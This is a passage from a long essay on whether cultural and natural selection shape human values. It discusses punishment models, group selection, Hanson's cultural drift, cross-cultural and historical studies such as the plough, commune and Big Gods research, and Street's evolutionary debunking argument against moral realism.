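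Critics doubt that people really punish others for failing to punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes two of Boyd and Richerson's models. In one, punishers targeted only free riders, and a substantial amount of cooperation survived. The result about "anything else" came from the other, in which punishers also targeted cooperators who didn't punish.

The distinction affects which norms can last. In the village, someone who spends 0.2 to make a neighbour dig gets 0.5 back from the neighbour's work, so a selfish villager might enforce digging without any pressure from others. Making a neighbour wear a hat brings nothing back. If people tolerate leniency, useless norms should decay while some useful ones survive, so selection within groups would no longer be neutral between norms. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* presents more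 recent models that support Boyd and Richerson's view that punishment can make any behaviour viable. In these models, cooperation evolves when the norm encourages punishment strongly enough compared with cooperation itself.

People may also enforce norms for private reasons. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* points out that a rule against taking too much lets people attack anyone they think owns too much. Such rivalry could sustain a norm even if it doesn't make the group better off.

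The norm a village ends up with can depend on accidents. If people lose 1 by obeying a norm, and lose 3 by breaking it when everyone punishes offenders and proportionally less when fewer do, obeying is worthwhile only if more than a third of the village punishes. Above that threshold, a norm can last for generations even if most people privately dislike it, but it can collapse quickly if the share of punishers falls below a third.

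### When groups with different norms compete

No one in either village gains by breaking its norm, whether that is wearing hats or digging ditches. But the ditch village is richer than the hat village by 5 per person, so it can feed more children and equip more fighters, and outsiders may want to move there or copy it. This process is called *cultural group selection*. Theorists also call it equilibrium selection when the competing groups each have a stable set of norms.

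Genetic theories of group selection faced the problem that a few selfish migrants can ruin a cooperative group, because selfish individuals do best inside it. But a selfish migrant to the ditch village does better by digging than by being shunned, so differences between villages survive migration as long as newcomers adopt the local norm faster than they arrive. Smith notes that in Boyd's recent account, the theory predicts norms that tend to benefit the group and that people follow out of self-interest, but doesn't predict that people will be altruists.

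A norm that helps a group compete may not benefit humanity. A village that required every young man to join raids could take over its neighbours' ditches and land, even if the raids left the valley as a whole poorer.

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tested whether groups disappear often enough for cultural group selection to matter. They used anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where clans fought frequent wars. According to the essay *The New Guinea Puzzle*, which summarises their figures, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups went extinct per generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans went extinct every 25 years.

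These rates can be used to estimate roughly how long a helpful norm would take to spread. Suppose only groups without the norm go extinct, and a random surviving group settles each vacant territory. At the median rate, the ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it rises by a factor of 1.2 per generation. To spread from 10% of groups to 90%, the norm needs that ratio to rise by a factor of 81, which takes 24 generations.

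| Groups lost per generation | Time for the norm to rise from 10% to 90% of groups |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | about 6,800 years |
| 16.7% (median) | about 600 years |
| 18% (Mae Enga) | about 550 years |
| 31.3% (highest) | about 290 years |

If the norm only halved a group's risk of extinction, the median case would take about 1,150 years. Selection by extinction could therefore have shaped customs over the thousands of years since farming began, but it is far too slow to explain an ideology that spreads across a continent in a few decades.

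Even these times may be too short. *The New Guinea Puzzle* explains that most members of a defeated clan survived and joined other clans in which they had relatives, and that cultural groups seldom went extinct, although clans often did. When one Mae Enga clan replaces another with the same customs, those customs don't become more or less common.

Groups can also change without dying out. People may move to a richer group or imitate it, and either can happen within a generation. But imitators can choose what to copy. A village might copy its neighbour's ditch without adopting the neighbour's religion, so selection could spread only the useful part of an ideology.

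### Rulers and majorities

An experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), which Cofnas describes, seems to show that groups with better norms attract members. In each of 30 rounds, anonymous participants chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without sanctions. Most started in the group without sanctions, where contributions to the shared pool collapsed. In the other group, punishment raised contributions almost to the maximum, and the great majority of participants moved there.

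Cofnas objects that real people rarely face such a choice. In the experiment, everyone could leave, and anyone could punish anyone else. A peasant could not punish a king, and for a hunter-gatherer expulsion often meant death. The participants also couldn't talk to each other. When Elinor Ostrom and colleagues (1992) let two groups discuss a similar problem before playing, both quickly agreed on a plan and on penalties for breaking it. Their yields averaged about 94% after subtracting fees and fines. They could predict what would happen without a good norm, so they didn't have to wait for selection to produce one.

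Cofnas complains more broadly that theories of cultural evolution neglect power. In 1492, Isabella and Ferdinand ordered the Jews of Spain to become Catholic, leave or die. More than two thirds of the Jews who had not already converted did so, at least in name. The two monarchs could change the distribution of beliefs in the country because soldiers obeyed them. A theorist could describe the conversions as individuals choosing the safer religion, but that would leave out why Judaism had suddenly become so dangerous.

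Rulers are not always so effective. Lewontin gave the example of the German princes, who from 1555 could impose their own religion on their territories. Lewens answered that the princes tended to enforce whichever religion already prevailed, and that subjects in the minority did not necessarily convert.

A majority can also hold power. Cofnas draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that in nomadic bands ordinary men united against anyone who tried to dominate them. According to Cofnas, such coalitions have deliberately shaped moral rules for around 250,000 years, mostly to promote the common good. People who refused to share meat and ignored reproaches risked expulsion or execution. Cofnas concludes that models in which individuals choose whom to copy misrepresent how moral norms began, though they may still work for other customs.

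Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, adds that a society's norms depend largely on the balance of power between its factions. In theory, the powerful can impose almost any norms, but those that frustrate many people's evolved impulses provoke more resistance and are less stable. So human nature makes some ideologies harder to maintain, but it doesn't determine which one a society will have.

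Power makes outcomes harder to predict when they depend on a ruler's personal convictions, but it can also favour some values over others from the start. Suppose two faiths, one tolerant and one intolerant, are equally popular, and a coin toss decides each generation which of them the ruler belongs to. An intolerant ruler converts 20% of the other faith's followers each generation, while a tolerant ruler converts nobody. After ten generations, five of them under intolerant rulers, the tolerant faith keeps only about a third of its followers. Competition between states could favour tolerance instead, if persecuted people take their skills and money to a tolerant rival.

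### Hanson's argument about drifting norms

Hanson believes that selection between cultures used to keep norms useful but is now too weak to do so. There were once many separate cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them. Now there are fewer, they resemble each other more, and wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes. Norms can then change in ways that make a culture less able to sustain itself. Hanson calls this cultural drift, and he includes both chance changes and those that activists bring about on purpose when nothing tests whether the results will last.

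Halving the differences in growth rate between cultures reduces the effect of selection to a quarter. Suppose half of humanity lives in cultures that grow by 10% per generation and half in cultures that shrink by 10%. The average growth rate is zero at first. After one generation, 55% of people belong to the growing cultures, so the average growth rate rises to 1%. If the cultures had grown and shrunk by 5% instead, it would have risen to only 0.25%.

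If norms everywhere also deteriorated, so that each culture's growth rate fell by half a percentage point per generation, selection would more than make up for this in the first case but not in the second. If there were only one culture, selection between cultures would stop.

Hanson thinks that business has largely escaped the problem, because many firms still compete and badly run ones fail. He expects drift mainly in areas of life where markets don't have control and the pressure to conform is strong. In his view, people are now rich and secure enough to indulge moral attitudes like those of their foraging ancestors. If this continues, he thinks, our civilisation might fall, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might replace it. He would prefer to let capitalism run much more of life, and suggests, for example, that investors could pay parents to raise children who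 will be profitable.

One objection is that people can correct bad norms without waiting for their culture to die. Smith argues that individuals and groups often evaluate and design their norms, largely out of self-interest, and Ostrom's participants did so within one experiment. But their situation was much easier than the one that worries Hanson, because they could work out in advance how a rule would affect their own earnings. The effects of a norm about family size may take a century to appear, and most will fall on other people.

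Harmful norms are also hard to identify. A reader of Hanson's blog observed that long survival as a test favours the values that the old religions share, but income per person often counts against traditional values. The same reader warned that norms that succeeded in past environments may not succeed in future ones. Some of what Hanson calls drift might therefore be adaptation to new conditions, and a few generations is too short a time to tell.

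Other readers denied that losing a competition makes a norm bad. They argued that if a moral reform leaves a society with fewer descendants, this counts against the reform only if it makes the world worse. Hanson answers that whatever people value about their civilisation, such as open inquiry, will last only as part of a package that can compete.

Several readers would rather protect cultural diversity than expand capitalism. This would address Hanson's complaint that there are too few cultures, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which norms will succeed. But diversity alone would not restore the selection he wants, because unsuccessful cultures would still have to shrink or change. Capitalism wouldn't necessarily select for norms that can sustain a society either, because a firm whose employees have no children can prosper for decades as long as it can hire people raised by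 others.

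## What the historical record shows

A few generations are too short to tell cultural drift from adaptation, but written and archaeological records span thousands of years. They cover enough societies to test whether people under similar pressures came to value similar things. The main difficulty is that societies copy, conquer and descend from one another, so a hundred societies with the same values may provide far fewer than a hundred independent cases.

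### What would count as evidence

Agreement between societies is good evidence of selection only if the societies developed separately. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented evidence from some 350 societies that certain marriage customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies had developed their customs independently, and anthropologists still call this question *Galton's problem*.

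Suppose a people has an even chance of adopting some custom. Ten unrelated peoples will all adopt it about once in a thousand times. But if the ten descend from two peoples, and each kept the customs it inherited, all ten will have it one time in four. Researchers can reduce the effect of shared ancestry by sampling from distant regions, by comparing neighbours who share most of their history, or by following migrants who take their customs to a new country.

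The evidence for any claim about fitness is also stronger if researchers can measure the supposed cause without knowing which values spread, as they can with soil, rainfall and the share of food that people buy.

A society's values can come to suit its circumstances through selection, reasoning or rulers' orders, and historical studies seldom separate these causes. The studies are more useful for judging how wide a range of values societies can hold and still last.

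### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse began with game theory, which describes several distinct problems that people can solve by cooperating. They predicted that people everywhere would morally approve of seven kinds of behaviour that solve these problems, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property.

They tested this on 60 societies that anthropologists had sampled at random within six world regions, partly to limit Galton's problem. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morals from ethnographers' reports and recorded every passage that presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of other people's aggression. Seven other passages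 about the Chuuk present respect for property as good.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Share of all societies that could disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | up to 5% |
| Helping relatives | 47 | up to 6% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | up to 7% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | up to 7% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | up to 8% |
| Bravery | 32 | up to 9% |
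| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 | up to 28% |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement the sample could have missed. If 28% of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed goods fairly, nine randomly chosen societies would still all approve about one time in 20. The calculation treats the societies as independent, but Curry and colleagues admit that their sample doesn't completely solve Galton's problem.

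The low figure for fairness may reflect the sources more than the societies. Ethnographers wrote about whatever caught their attention, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs of source text. The coders also disagreed about fairness at first. One had counted every kind of sharing, while the other two, who co-wrote the study, had counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute.

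A bigger weakness is that the study's categories are broad. Taking revenge for an injury and forgiving somebody who apologises both count as reciprocity, and avenging a dead relative counts as helping one's family. A society that demands revenge and one that prizes forgiveness can therefore count as agreeing. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the seven values very differently, with the duty to take revenge overwhelming in some and group solidarity coming first in others.

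In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom wondered what would falsify the theory. He asked whether communities of anarchists who reject deference to superiors are a problem for it or can be set aside. He also pointed out that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation.

The study fits best with the view that selection removes only ruinous values. A society that despised courage and praised child neglect would probably not last long, and no such society appeared in the sample. But a monarchy, a democracy and a theocracy could each approve of all seven behaviours, so selection would still leave a very wide range of values.

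### Energy, ploughs and markets

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), thinks a society's source of energy greatly limits which kinds of society can succeed, and that each kind rewards particular values. In his view, foragers did best if they valued equality and were fairly ready to use violence, while farmers did best if they accepted hierarchy and used less violence. According to a summary of the book, fossil-fuel societies have moved back towards equality and even further away from violence.

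If Morris is right, selection determines much of what people value, but the values it favours change whenever people's source of energy does. He expects our values to stop being useful at some point, because the way we capture energy is changing again.

His claim about farmers rests on better evidence than his claim about modern societies. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and kings and nobles later came to rule in Egypt, China, Mexico and Peru. But industry based on fossil fuels began only once, in Britain, and spread from there along with British trade, guns and ideas. Some societies also don't fit his account well. The citizens of classical Athens governed themselves in a farming society, although they owned slaves and excluded women, and several of the twentieth century's most violent dictatorships were industrial.

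Morris writes in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that "each age gets the thought it needs", and a reviewer for The Humanist warned that this risked tautology. The warning resembles the old complaint that "the survival of the fittest" is circular, but Morris can avoid the problem as long as he measures energy separately from values and uses it to predict them.

*Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017) describes an exchange between Morris and the classicist Richard Seaford, one of four commentators in Morris's book. Seaford objected that Morris assumed that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and so made the ideology of late capitalism look natural. Morris dismissed the charge. The political use of a theory doesn't show that it is false, but Seaford is right that a match between values and energy doesn't by itself show what produced the match.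 The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, another commentator, distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold. A theory of why people hold certain values doesn't settle whether they ought to hold them.

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested the economist Ester Boserup's claim that the plough encouraged the belief that a woman's place is in the home. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so men did most of it, whereas women did much of the farm work where people used hoes.

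Alesina and colleagues matched records of how each people traditionally farmed with data on its living descendants. They found that the descendants of plough users have less equal attitudes to gender, and that fewer of the women take part in the workforce, politics and business. Women's employment is more than ten percentage points lower in countries with a plough heritage than in those without one. The pattern also holds between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district, so national laws can't explain all of it.

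Peoples who already kept women at home may have been more willing to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues predicted plough use from how well the climate suited crops that benefit most from the plough, such as wheat. Societies with higher predicted plough use also had less equal gender norms, and attitudes to women could not have changed the climate. But climates good for wheat may have affected gender norms in other ways, for example by supporting early states and the religions that spread with them. Plough farming was also concentrated in Europe, Asia and North Africa, so societies that used the plough may have similar gender norms because of their shared history.

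The study's most useful comparison is among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They grew up in the country where they were born, and hardly any of them will ever use a plough, yet those whose ancestors used one still hold less egalitarian beliefs. The environment therefore made one kind of norm predictable, as Morris would expect. But the norm long outlasted the conditions that favoured it, which suggests that selection was too weak to adapt it to the new ones.

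*Markets.* *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) measured behaviour rather than stated beliefs. In the study, 2,148 people from 15 populations, ranging from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to residents of Missouri, divided a day's local wage with an anonymous partner. Some played the ultimatum game, in which the partner can refuse the offer, and some played the dictator game, in which the partner can't. In a third game, an onlooker could pay to have a stingy divider fined.

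People offered more in places where households bought more of their food. Offers rose by roughly 2 to 3.4% of the stake for every 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories bought in the market. Larger communities were also more willing to punish. According to the statistical model, the most common attitude in a community of 50 is to punish no offer, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish any offer below half.

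The link with markets has predicted new results fairly well. Henrich and colleagues found it in an earlier project, then found it again after replacing ten of the populations with new ones. There were exceptions, such as the Au of New Guinea, who buy about 1% of their calories but made relatively high offers.

The result for religion is weaker. Followers of Christianity or Islam offered 6% more of the stake in the dictator game and 10% more in the ultimatum game, but hardly any more when an onlooker could punish. Religion's effect on offers disappeared when Henrich and colleagues controlled for continent. Nearly nine in ten participants followed a world religion, and the others were concentrated in a few places, so the effects of religion and region are hard to separate.

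The games may not show that markets make people fairer. Playing for cash with an anonymous partner may remind people of shopping, so those used to markets may simply apply market habits. Fair-minded peoples may also attract more trade. If markets do produce fairness towards strangers, this again supports the idea that circumstances influence values. But such fairness is useful to nearly everybody who lives by trade, whatever they want to buy, so it is closer to a general trait than to an ideology.

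### Communes and moralising gods

Communes offer a more direct test of particular creeds. Americans have founded hundreds of them, and most failed. Their founders usually announced their beliefs at the start, before anyone knew whether the commune would last.

Nineteenth-century religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites Stephan and Stephan's count of 143 communes, in which 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years but only 17% of the secular ones did. On average, a religious commune had about a 4.5% chance of breaking up each year, and a secular one about a 16% chance.

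Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, recorded the rituals and restrictions that 83 nineteenth-century communes imposed on members, such as rules about food, clothing and contact with outsiders. They theorised that demanding rules keep out people who want the benefits of a commune but don't want to work for it. Religious communes with more of these demanding rules did last longer, but extra rules made no difference to how long secular communes lasted. The rules may help only when members consider them sacred. However, founders weren't assigned their creeds at random, and people who were already devoted to one another might have both accepted harder rules and stayed together longer.

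Bader and colleagues found that religious communes had no survival advantage in modern times. They followed 454 communes from a 1995 directory to see which still existed in 2000. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land all affected its chances, but once they took such factors into account, religion had no significant direct effect.

Religion may still help communes by persuading members to join in large numbers and buy land together. The directory also left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most durable religious communities, and five years is a short period. Still, many of the earlier studies compared religious and secular communes without examining what else differed between them.

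If religion does help communities last, many different religions seem able to do so. Catholic monks, Hutterites and Shakers disagree about a great deal, yet all have kept communities going for centuries. A community can also survive without spreading. The Shakers, who are celibate, have lasted more than 200 years, but only a handful remain. The evidence therefore supports selection for demanding, sacred rules more than selection for any one creed.

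According to the *Big Gods* hypothesis, strangers may be able to trust each other if they believe that a god watches them and punishes those who wrong others, and this trust lets societies grow. If so, selection would have favoured a specific religious belief.

In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that seemed to refute this. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, they used Seshat, a databank of historical societies, to examine 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They concluded that moralising gods appeared only after societies had grown to around a million people, which was too late to explain the growth.

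*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that an earlier study's conclusion depended on how it treated gaps in the record. In 490 of the 801 observations (61%), nobody knew whether people had believed in moralizing gods, and the earlier study had counted all of these as cases where the belief was absent. In Hawai'i, for example, the gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote the beliefs down, although people there had probably held them well before.

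When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown cases, the result reversed, and moralising gods came before the growth in complexity. They also found that moving each first appearance back by one century was enough to reverse the original comparison. In six of the 12 regions that mattered most, moralising gods entered the record with conquerors or missionaries. Without those regions, complexity grew at about the same rate before and after the gods appeared.

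Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 because of the missing data, according to the notice reproduced by Retraction Watch, a website about withdrawn research. But they stood by their conclusion. One member's blog post, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, later carried an update saying that two corrected analyses supported the original finding. The corrected article, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that fixing the errors did not significantly change the main results. In 2023, Peter Turchin and colleagues analysed an expanded Seshat databank and concluded that warfare, supported by greater resources, had driven both social complexity and moralising religion.

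The dates still seem too uncertain to show whether belief in Big Gods came before large societies. Even if we knew the order, it wouldn't settle the matter, because a belief that arrived late could still help to hold a large society together. Conquest makes it even harder to tell what the belief contributed, because a creed could spread that way by making armies stronger or because its followers happened to have better cavalry. If the Big Gods hypothesis is true, selection would favour something that Christianity and Islam have in common, so the hypothesis wouldn't explain why a region became Christian rather than Muslim.

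### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

In 1700 slavery was legal in most of the world, and today no state officially allows it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition was far from inevitable, and that we could easily have had a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery.

MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) points out that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anybody organised against it. In Brown's account, the campaign of the 1780s grew out of unusual circumstances. A few Quakers had spent decades persuading other Quakers to free their slaves, and the American Revolution then gave the British a reason to prove their virtue. Like Britain, the Netherlands was rich and commercial, but it had no comparable popular movement and kept slavery in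 its colonies until 1863.

The best-known opposing account is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were in decline and no longer suited an industrial economy. If so, some industrial country would eventually have abolished slavery even without the Quakers. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807. Abolition was also expensive. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for 60 years.

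Drescher's evidence undermines Williams's explanation of the timing, but a critic of MacAskill could still argue that slavery would have ended later, because modern industry needs educated workers who can change jobs, and it is hard to force people to do skilled work well. But foreign labourers, most of them forced, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce in 1944. That system lasted only a few years, during a war, so it shows that industry can use forced labour, but not that a country relying on it could keep up with its rivals for a century.

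Independent cases of abolition would help to decide the question, but there are few. Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to end the slave trade, and most later abolitionists knew about the British example, so the nearly 200 states that now ban slavery may amount to little more than one observation. Some rulers did act independently. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 but withdrew the ban within a few years. Korea freed most of its government's slaves in 1801 but kept private slavery until 1894. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

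These cases suggest that opposition to slavery can arise in unrelated societies and can easily fail. Britain was the world's leading economic power for most of the 60 years in which it paid to suppress the slave trade, so any selection against this expensive moral commitment did not act quickly. The evidence fits the view that several outcomes could have survived and that accidents helped determine which did, but it doesn't show how likely each outcome was.

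### Liberal democracy and American size

In his 1989 essay *The End of History?*, Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy had no serious ideological rivals left. He later argued that history leads there because modern science and military competition push countries towards industry and markets, and people's desire for recognition as equals pushes them towards democracy. If he is right, industrial societies should converge on one set of political values from different starting points.

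Azar Gat argues in *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (2007) that communism failed because its economy was inefficient, but that the capitalist dictatorships of Germany and Japan lost their wars mainly because they were too small. They were medium-sized countries fighting the United States, which throughout the twentieth century was more powerful than the next two strongest states combined. In 1940 the United States had about 132 million people and Japan about 73 million. Gat infers that without a democracy of that size, the liberal powers might well have lost the century's great struggles. The United States became so large because it expanded across a continent, attracted immigrants and stayed united, which liberal values only partly explain.

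Gat's opponents can reply that liberal institutions help countries become rich, and that wealth wins wars. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence for the first claim, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so a simple comparison would confuse the effects of democracy with those of recovery. The researchers therefore compared countries that became democratic with others whose economies had recently performed similarly. They found that democracy raises income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years.

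A gain of 20% is substantial, but much smaller than the gap in population between the United States and Japan in 1940. It also looks more like a one-off gain than permanently faster growth. A dictatorship that afterwards grew a tenth of a percentage point a year faster would catch up in about 180 years. All the data come from a period when the world's richest country was a democracy that traded with other democracies and often protected them. So the study can't show whether democracy would have brought the same benefit in a world led by a victorious Germany. It supports a real but limited advantage for democracy under the conditions since 1960.

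The spread of democracy doesn't give us many independent cases either. The Allies occupied West Germany and Japan and supervised their new constitutions, and many former colonies began with institutions modelled on those of their rulers. Countries also tend to become democratic in regional waves, as in Latin America in the 1980s and eastern Europe after 1989. Agreement that comes largely from one source is weaker evidence, whether about selection or about moral truth.

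The convergence has not continued either. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates political systems with the help of thousands of experts, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies were in the majority for the first time in over 20 years. About 72% of the world's people lived in them, the highest share since 1978. That share depends heavily on a few large countries. V-Dem classes India as an autocracy that holds elections, and reclassifying India alone as a democracy would lower the share to about 54%.

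These figures are hard to reconcile with strong selection for liberal democracy, but they don't refute Fukuyama, who was writing about the long run. They also fit Gat's account, in which China's size now supports authoritarian capitalism as America's size supported democracy. Liberal democracy did very well in the environment that occurred, but we don't know how many other possible environments would have suited it.

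### Whether agreement would last

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that, by default, people will eventually agree on the right values and act on them. They see more hope in bargains between groups that want different things.

Agreement today may be a poor guide to agreement later, since people can support the same policies for different reasons. People who want to build cathedrals and people who want to plant forests might vote alike for years, and discover their disagreement only when they had enough land and money to start.

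MacAskill's companion essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that the values of whoever happens to hold power at a critical moment could last for a very long time. In the past, rulers' influence was limited because they died, their heirs had other ideas, and foreign rivals remained. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove some of these limits, for example by enforcing a constitution according to its founders' wishes long after their deaths. No earlier society had such means, so we can't test the prediction directly against the historical record. But the children of immigrants in the plough study inherited their norms without any such enforcement, in countries where most people around them had other views.

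## Whether agreement on values would be evidence of moral truth

If immigrants' children share their ancestors' norms only because they inherited them, their agreement isn't evidence that the norms are right. Agreement would be stronger evidence if societies had reached it independently. Maya and Babylonian astronomers separately found the cycle of Venus because the planet has that cycle. Some philosophers similarly think that people everywhere will come to condemn slavery because it really is wrong.

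These philosophers are *moral realists*. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. For a realist, torture would still be wrong if everybody approved of it, however carefully they had thought about it. *Antirealists* deny that such truths exist, but many of them accept that people make moral mistakes. On one antirealist view, a judgement is true for a person if they would still hold it after making all their judgements consistent with one another and with the facts. A man who despises foreigners could then be wrong by his own standards.

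Factual beliefs converge when people have a common target, get feedback from their errors and use the same belief in decisions with varying stakes. Realists and antirealists dispute whether values have a common target. Feedback is also a problem, because a state that wrongly admires conquest may win its wars, and if it loses them, it learns only that it was weak. Varying stakes help less with values than with facts. A clan's loyalty to its own members guides decisions about marriage, trade and war, and bad results in one of these may lead the clan to moderate that loyalty, but the results show only how well loyalty serves the clan's other aims.

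### Street's dilemma

Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced the content of human values. People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should repay help. They could conceivably have thought the reverse, or have taken the colour purple as a reason to scream. But creatures that took kinship as a reason to attack would have left few descendants.

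In Street's account, selection acted on tendencies simpler than complete moral judgements, like a bird's urge to feed its young, and these tendencies influence what people judge on reflection. Male lions often kill cubs that they didn't father, and the mothers soon mate with them. Street argues that if humans had evolved similar tendencies, their considered moral views would have been different.

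Realists have to say how selection pressures on our values relate to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by luck, just as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Realists would then have to conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken.

If realists say instead that selection and moral truth are related, they must claim that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, because recognising them was useful. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. On her account, judging that one should repay help made people repay it, which brought them more help, much as a reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface prevents a burn. The judgement would have been equally useful whether or not it was true. Her explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as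 treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Realists who reject that tendency can't say it evolved because people recognised a moral truth.

She concludes that we should give up realism. In her view, selection and other causes gave people their first attitudes, and truths about value depend on which attitudes survive scrutiny in light of the others. If so, it is no coincidence that selection made people think breaking a leg is bad and that it is bad.

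Selection can still favour true beliefs when their truth makes them useful. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins, in *When Do Evolutionary Explanations of Belief Debunk Belief?* (2015), call this connection a "Milvian bridge". The name comes from the battle that Constantine won in 312, according to Christian tradition because Christianity was true. Beliefs about predators have such a bridge, since believing that a leopard is near usually helps only if one is. Griffiths and Wilkins think that the bridge extends to science, because people test scientific theories with the same faculties they use in everyday life. They find no such bridge for moral beliefs if moral truths are independent of us. Repaying help is useful because of how other people respond, whether or not there is also a moral truth about it.

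Realists could try to connect selection to moral truth by identifying moral facts with ordinary ones. If goodness is whatever helps groups cooperate, selection could have made people sensitive to goodness for the same reason that it made them sensitive to predators. Street replies that people would still need to find out which ordinary facts are the moral ones. They would have to choose between candidates such as cooperation, happiness and obedience to God using the very values that selection had influenced. Artiga (2015), however, argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to such a connection fail.

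Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by asking whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, selection gave people many correct values without tracking goodness, because it made them enjoy certain things and judge those things to be good. If not, people's values are mostly wrong, and realists should accept that. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry. But intelligent lions could defend their own morals in the same way, by assuming that killing another male's cubs is usually good. The argument shows that realists can hold a consistent position, but it gives nobody an independent reason to believe their own starting assumption.

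Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that our values are false. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. One species of baobab is in fact native to Australia, but if the pill was your only reason for the belief, you should stop relying on it until you can check. With moral beliefs, people disagree about what checking would involve.

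### Whether reasoning could find moral truths

Street's dilemma assumes that selection influenced what people value. If selection had given them only memory, patience and the ability to plan, it would not have pushed their values in any direction. The argument for neutrality does not answer the dilemma for realists, because it concerns agents that plan far ahead, while Street's premise concerns ancestors who, like Christiano's squirrel, couldn't. Selection could therefore have shaped the values of early humans and still be nearly neutral between the goals of their most capable descendants.

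The evidence for Street's premise is also strongest for very broad values, such as care for one's children. She suggests in a note that selection probably favoured flexibility in values above all, so that people could adjust to their circumstances. It would be much harder to argue that selection built in a preference for republics over monarchies.

Several realists reply that a general ability to reason is enough to discover moral truths. Selection didn't favour our ancestors for understanding astrophysics, yet some people now understand it. Derek Parfit suggested that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. William FitzPatrick argues that people who develop their reasoning within a tradition of inquiry can think about ethics independently, as they do about mathematics. He thinks debunkers often assume, without showing it,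 that evolution explains the beliefs these people reach.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) use this reply to defend Henry Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, according to which everyone has reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, but it would seem to work against anyone who cared as much about strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that people came to accept the principle by reasoning. They also give weight to independent agreement among careful thinkers.

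Street answers that people can assess some of their values only by using others. If selection corrupted the values they began with, then when they reflect they are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". The farmer who had to rank a plough, a cart and a horse shows how little consistency can achieve alone. If he compares them in pairs, his three answers can combine in eight ways, six of which give a consistent ranking. If exactly one ranking is correct and he has no other information, becoming consistent raises his chance of holding it from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6. With four goods, it rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 24. Learning more facts could help him if he wants the plough only for a good harvest, but he wouldn't learn from them what to want for its own sake.

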